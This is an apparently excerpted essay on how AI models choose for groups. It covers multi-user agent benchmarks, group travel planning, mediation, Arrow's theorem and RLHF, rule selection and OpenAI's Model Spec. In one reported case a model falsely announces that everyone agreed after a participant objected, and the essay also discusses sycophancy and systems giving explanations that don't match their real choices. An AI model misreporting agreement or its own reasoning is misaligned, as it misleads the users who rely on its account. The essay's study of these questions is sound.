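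For the test, 284 people judged recommendations for 16 imaginary groups of five, whose members had rated ten restaurants. The system chose the sum rule for six groups, taking turns for four, and each of the other rules once or twice.

| Method | Fair | Group will be satisfied | Group will agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks the rule | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Taking turns | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
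| Sum rule | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Maximin | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

The model's choices did well, but overall the methods differed statistically significantly only on whether the group would agree. The model's clearest advantage over the sum rule was in groups with two opposing camps, where people found its choices fairer and more likely to win agreement.

A disagreement between two friends is similar to a three-to-two split in a group, but not the same. The people who judged the recommendations were also outsiders, who assessed whether a restaurant seemed fair to five imaginary diners and were not choosing a place to eat themselves. Because the researchers trained the model to predict such judgements, the test shows that it can find choices that outsiders like, but the diners might not like them.

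### Assistants that serve several people

Companies are starting to build language models into tools that teams use. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers usually train these models to serve one user at a time. The researchers had to combine everyone's messages into one text, with a label for each speaker, because the interfaces they tested had no separate roles for different users.

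Researchers tested 26 models on three tasks with simulated users. In the first, the model received conflicting requests from people with different levels of authority and had to decide which to follow. In the second, it had to give confidential information only to those entitled to it. In the third, it had to schedule a meeting by asking people when they were free.

Scheduling was the hardest of these tasks and the closest to choosing a restaurant, since everyone who must attend counts equally. The best model, GLM-5.3, found a suitable time in 80.1% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, which never failed to apply a named rule in Du's experiment, succeeded in only 68.5% and 69.4%, respectively. Du gave the models every rating at the start, while here they had to find the missing information and keep track of the answers. One older model, Llama-3-70B, announced that everyone agreed after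 a participant had said that the time didn't suit them.

The confidentiality task matters to friends who tell an assistant things they wouldn't tell each other. One might admit that they can't afford the Armenian restaurant or would be happy to stay at home. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information. These tests used company secrets such as salaries, so an assistant might do better or worse with a friend's reasons for avoiding a restaurant.

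Yang and colleagues describe the assistant's aim as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities, within limits such as privacy rules. *Harness-MU* (2026) uses a similar formula in which the weights depend on each user's authority. For two friends with equal authority, this is the sum rule. A developer who adopts the formula to handle an office hierarchy therefore also chooses between C and D. Yang and colleagues say they are testing whether models follow explicit policies and are leaving the general problem of combining preferences to later work.

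### Preferences in ordinary language

Friends tend to say that they "could do Burmese" or "had enough Cuban food last week" and rarely give numerical ratings, so an assistant has to work out how strongly they feel.

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models plan for groups, using 650 trips for two to six travellers. Other language models play the travellers, each with a hidden list of things they must have, prefer, would rather avoid or will not accept. The travellers speak only when the assistant addresses them or when a plan violates a strong preference, so the assistant has to ask questions. In 77.4% of the trips, at least two travellers have conflicting preferences. The assistant can ask someone to compromise or split the group for part of the trip, which lowers its score.

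No model produced a workable plan more than 12% of the time. A plan had to pass nine checks on matters such as transport, hotels and costs, so this result mainly shows that planning a trip is difficult and doesn't show that the models treated anyone unfairly.

Cheng and colleagues measure fairness separately by dividing the lowest traveller score by the highest. If two travellers score 2 and 4, fairness is 50%. If they score 12 and 14, it is 86%, although the gap between them is the same. The ratio therefore makes sense only if the scores have a meaningful zero as well as a common scale. A trip scores zero when someone's satisfied and violated wishes cancel out, and it isn't obvious that it should.

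In other systems, language models both represent the travellers and negotiate for them. In *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), simulated travellers discuss an itinerary and then accept it, reject it or give it a score. *MIND* (2026) compares its own negotiation method with a debate in which the simulated travellers vote in every round. It cites earlier evidence that voting works better than seeking consensus on reasoning tasks, but notes that travel planning has no single correct answer. Voting therefore won't necessarily help a group choose a fair holiday.

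### Mediation compared with voting

A model could also mediate, taking input from both sides and proposing a compromise in words. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Uchoa and colleagues that compared this kind of mediation with a numerical rule. The mediator could favour marginalised groups, while the rule tended to produce the highest overall benefit.

This sounds like the difference between maximin and the sum rule. Forster and colleagues note that Uchoa and colleagues tried only one numerical rule, and that a different one might have protected the worst-off as well as the mediator did. To show that conversation itself helps, a study would have to compare the mediator with maximin too.

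Forster and colleagues also discuss a tourism system by Banerjee and colleagues that combines negotiation with voting. Separate models promote popular destinations, sustainable ones and those that suit the user. The method of combining their proposals strongly affected how stable the results were and how often the system made things up. But the models represent three aims that one traveller could hold, so this differs from choosing for two people who each care about their own evening.

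Forster and colleagues cite evidence that negotiation between models can favour whichever model produces the first or most articulate message. If the same is true when a model mediates between people, the friend who writes first or more persuasively could have an advantage. The sum and maximin rules don't have this problem, because they give the same result whichever friend submits their ratings first.

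Language models have had some success as mediators in politics. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that people often prefer group statements written by language models to those produced with human mediators. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* discusses one such system, which helps people with different views find common ground. But a group statement can include a point from each side or leave a disagreement open, while two friends who want to eat together at different restaurants have to choose one. Zaghouani also warns that mediation by models alone may put too much weight on agreement and hide real differences.

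### False ratings and real friends

The experiments on combining ratings assume the ratings are honest, but friends who know how a chatbot chooses could exaggerate. In the example, the first friend prefers D to C, and can make D win under both the sum and maximin rules by rating D 10 and C 0. The second friend prefers C, and can make it win under both rules by rating everything else 0. If both exaggerate in these ways, D wins under the sum rule by 10 to 9, and all five restaurants tie under maximin.

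Since the models in Du's experiment nearly always picked one of these two rules' winners, a false rating would probably work on them too, unless they treated it as suspect. Yang and colleagues included dishonest users, but these users lied about what they were authorised to see, not about what they liked, so the results don't show whether a model would detect that a friend who claims to hate four of five restaurants had happily eaten at two of them last month.

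Real friends may also behave differently from the people in these studies. Du's MovieLens users didn't know they had been paired, and the people who judged Waterschoot and colleagues' recommendations were thinking about strangers. Yang and colleagues used simulated users, as did Cheng and colleagues. Two friends who read a recommendation together can object to it, offer to give way this time or realise that they both want something else. To learn whether a model helps with that, researchers would have to let pairs of people choose with and without it, then ask both people afterwards whether they were happy with the choice.

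## Who chooses the rule when an AI system decides

When the sum and maximin rules disagree, language models usually recommend an option without asking how to weigh the two people's ratings. The rule then depends on how the developers trained the model, and the two people may not notice that there was a choice of rules. Some researchers conclude from Arrow's theorem that no acceptable rule exists. If they are right, letting the two people choose the rule may not help.

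### Whether Arrow's theorem makes alignment impossible

*Alignment* means making an AI system act in accordance with human preferences and values. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, examines a common way of doing this, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer that people prefer. Mishra asks whether a group could do this democratically. His argument from Arrow's theorem has five steps:

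1. Everyone who gives feedback can rank all the possible answers.
2. The developers need a rule that turns any set of such rankings into a transitive group ranking.
3. The rule should satisfy Pareto and Arrow's independence, and it should have no dictator.
4. By Arrow's theorem, no rule does all this if there are three or more answers.
5. Therefore no unique voting rule can align a model while treating everyone equally.

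The first three steps are assumptions, and the fourth follows from them, but the fifth doesn't. Arrow's theorem implies only that every rule violates some condition, so one rule could still be better than all the others.

The theorem also doesn't make all rules equally bad. The Borda rule fails only one of Arrow's conditions, independence. A rule that always ranks the Cuban restaurant first, the Armenian second and the Burmese third also fails only one, Pareto. Few people would think the two rules equally unfair. Some cases are also easy to decide, since fallback bargaining finds a single winner in 30 of the 36 profiles with three restaurants.

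Developers who use RLHF already have a rule, whether or not they chose it deliberately. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that the standard training method ranks answers as the Borda rule does. Suppose two friends rank three restaurants abc and bca, and each compares every pair. Option b wins three comparisons, a wins two and c wins one. These totals are also their Borda points. The training method gives each option a score that predicts how often people prefer it, so b gets the highest score.

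Mishra's stronger claim, that no model can be aligned with everyone through RLHF, rests on Sen's theorem about personal rights. In Mishra's example, two people rank three statements a model could make about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it isn't (2), or that its agenda is too complicated for either label (3). Person A ranks them 3, 1, 2, and person B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual preferences means ranking 3 above 1 and, because B feels strongly, 2 above 3.

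These two judgements are compatible with Pareto, because the model can choose 2, which is B's favourite. If A had the final say between 1 and 2, the rankings would contradict each other. 1 would be above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1 because both people prefer 3 to 1. But what a model tells everyone about a political party does not seem to be A's private business in the way that the colour of A's bedroom walls is.

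A model can also give different people different answers. Mishra recommends aligning models with particular groups of users. This avoids a joint choice unless people need the same answer, as two friends do when they want to eat together.

Conitzer and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They point out that Arrow's theorem led to a huge literature on weakening his conditions, and that researchers have studied the strengths and weaknesses of many methods. This seems the better lesson, since developers have to use some method anyway.

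### Voting on the rule

The friends could choose the rule themselves, but that is another joint choice. With the ratings for restaurants A to E, the maximin rule picks D, which the first friend prefers, and the sum rule picks C, which the second prefers. If both friends know this, the first will probably argue for maximin and the second for the sum rule. They could look for a rule for choosing between rules, but they would disagree about that rule in the same way, and so on without end.

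*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) cites studies which found that voters in larger groups also often prefer the voting rule that helps their candidate.

One way to end the regress might be to use a *self-selective* rule, which always wins when people use it to choose between itself and other rules. People rank the competing rules by the results they would produce. Semih Koray proved in 2000 that only dictatorships are self-selective among rules that name exactly one winner from any number of options, favour no option by name and always pick a shared favourite.

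Suppose the friends' rankings are abc and bca, and they use the Borda rule with a casting vote for the first friend, which picks b. They then use the same rule to decide whether to keep it or let the first friend choose the restaurant, which would lead to a. The first friend prefers the change and the second opposes it, so each option gets one point, and the first friend's casting vote replaces the Borda rule with a dictatorship. A dictator facing the same kind of choice would keep the dictatorship, because no other rule could give them a better restaurant.

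This is less damaging to other rules than it sounds, because a rule can be fair even if someone who already knows its outcome would vote to replace it. The friends have a better chance of agreeing on a rule if they choose one for a whole year of dinners, before either knows who will have the stronger preferences each week. This won't work if the first friend already expects to always give way. But often both friends will simply accept some procedure, and then they don't need a further rule to justify it.

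### Picking the most consistent rule

Berker and colleagues propose a way of choosing a rule without asking people which one they want. Their method, *Aggregation by Consistency*, works as follows:

1. Make a list of acceptable rules.
2. Divide the voters into two groups at random, and apply each rule to both groups separately.
3. For each rule, count the pairs of options that the two groups' rankings put in opposite orders. A pair that is tied in either ranking counts as half.
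4. Repeat this with other random divisions, and pick the rule with the least disagreement on average.

The method is based on the idea that a result shouldn't depend much on who happened to take part. Suppose a third of the voters rank the options abc, a third acb and a third bca, and we divide the voters into two groups. If we rank the options by their number of first places, c comes last in both groups in nearly every division, because nobody ranks it first. If we rank them by how few last places they have, the order in each group is mostly chance, because each option is last for a third of the voters. Counting first places is therefore the better rule by this method.

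Berker and colleagues prove that their method has several attractive properties. Reversing every voter's ranking also reverses the chosen rule, so counting first places, for example, becomes counting last places. If only the first places contain information and the rest of each ranking is random, the method picks the rule that counts first places, given enough voters. No method that picks whichever rule gives voters the highest total utility can always do this. If every rule on the list is anonymous and neutral, the whole procedure is too.

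The method also has two faults. It may pick the same rule for each of two groups of voters but a different one when the groups vote together. An option can also do worse because someone ranks it higher, since the change may make the method switch rules. Berker and colleagues prove that any anonymous method with the properties in the previous paragraph must have the first fault, and that the upside-down property alone causes the second.

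They tested the method on 25 elections in American cities. In 21 of them, at least one rule gave both groups the same ranking, but it wasn't always the same rule. They also used it to compare ways of combining reviewers' scores for 119 proposals to use a telescope. The disagreement between the two halves was 36% of the maximum possible with average scores and 44% with each proposal's lowest score.

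The comparison resembles the one between the sum and maximin rules, but it doesn't show that the sum rule is fairer. Reviewers are all trying to judge a proposal's quality, so one unusually low score may be a mistake. But a friend's low rating usually means the friend would have a bad evening.

The method can't be used to choose between these rules for two people, because a useful division puts one friend in each group. When only one person votes, the Borda rule, majority rule and fallback bargaining all return that person's ranking, so the two groups' results disagree by the same amount under each rule. With ratings, the sum and maximin rules also tie, because an option's total is the same as its lowest rating when only one person rates it. For larger groups, someone still has to list the acceptable rules and decide how to measure disagreement, which raises the same problem as listing the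 restaurants.

### What the system could do instead

An AI system with no agreed rule could ask the friends. They may know things the ratings don't show, such as who gave way last time. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that a model should point out conflicts between values instead of smoothing them over, and revise its answers for good reasons but not under pressure.

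The system may hear from only one friend, who can name whichever rule suits them. A model that tends to agree with its user makes this worse. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* cites a proof by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia that training on feedback biased towards agreement strengthens this tendency. The system should therefore ask both friends, and treat an answer from only one of them as that person's opinion. If their answers differ, it still needs another way to decide.

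The system could apply a rule that the developer announced in advance. Neither friend could then suspect that it picked the rule to suit the other. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues more generally that publishing rules for how models should behave lets people tell whether a particular behaviour is intended or a mistake, and means the company has to make any change openly. It also argues that greater intelligence doesn't remove the need for such rules, because intelligence alone can't settle trade-offs between values. This applies to the choice between C and D. The models in Du's experiment could apply both rules perfectly, but that ability didn't settle which one they should use.

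Mishra similarly suggests that developers disclose their voting rule in the *model card*, a document that describes a model. But friends who know the rule can exaggerate their ratings to exploit it, and an inflexible rule may give a harsh result that nobody foresaw. The developer has also chosen the rule for people who never agreed to it.

If the system instead chooses a rule for each case and explains its choice, it can take the circumstances into account. It might use maximin when one friend has had a terrible week, and the sum rule otherwise. For an ordinary dinner, a quick recommendation that both friends can reject may be worth more to them than a careful procedure. However, a system that has already seen the ratings can pick a rule because it gives a particular result, and its explanation may not match how it chose. These risks matter more if the friends are buying a house together.

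*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) warns that companies have practical reasons to prefer a single consistent answer, which can hide legitimate disagreement. It argues that a system should deal with many partly conflicting sets of values rather than an average of them.

One way to follow this advice is for the system to show the friends only the efficient options, C and D, with both friends' ratings. It can do this without weighing one friend's points against the other's. But the friends still have to choose, and if they disagree about every pair of restaurants, every restaurant stays on the list. A system that shortens the list further makes part of the decision for them.

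A coin toss between the friends' favourites produces a decision and gives neither friend a reason to lie, but it can miss a good compromise. The friends should use their own coin, because they can't easily check a toss that a chatbot claims to have made.

Developers may be able to get a similar effect without a lottery. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves, for a simplified mathematical model of preferences, that a single AI can have the same expected impact as picking a person at random and following that person's preferences. This could be useful for an AI that makes many decisions for many people, but it is less useful for one dinner, because an average over many decisions doesn't help whoever loses.

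When two friends are both present, it seems best for the system to recommend a shared favourite immediately if they have one. If they don't have one, it can show them the efficient options with both ratings, ask both of them, and suggest a coin toss if they still disagree. A system that has to act when it can't reach them both, such as one that books a table as soon as one becomes free, needs a rule they accepted beforehand.

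### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The edition of 27 October 2025 settles conflicts between instructions mainly by their source. OpenAI's instructions come first, then those of developers who build products with its models, then those of users. This ranking doesn't help when two friends disagree, because both are users.

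When two instructions have equal authority, the 2025 edition tells the model to follow the later one. This makes sense when one person changes their mind, but in a shared conversation it seems to favour whoever types last. If the first friend asks for the maximin rule and the second then asks for the highest total, the model should apparently recommend C. The problem needn't arise if the friends only describe their tastes and ask for a fair choice, since "I'd rather go to D" is a preference, not an instruction.

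Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI was testing a feature in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan that lets several people use ChatGPT together in a group chat for tasks such as planning a holiday.

The developer of a restaurant app could instruct the model to treat everyone in a conversation equally and to apply a particular rule. Developers' instructions outrank users', so neither friend could then change the rule by typing last, but the developer would have chosen it for them.

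OpenAI has revised the document several times since October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an 18 August 2026 update mainly about teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do. A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. According to the announcement in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, this revision reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency, and changes some default behaviour. The announcement doesn't mention users who disagree with each other, and the 2025 rule about later messages may no longer apply.
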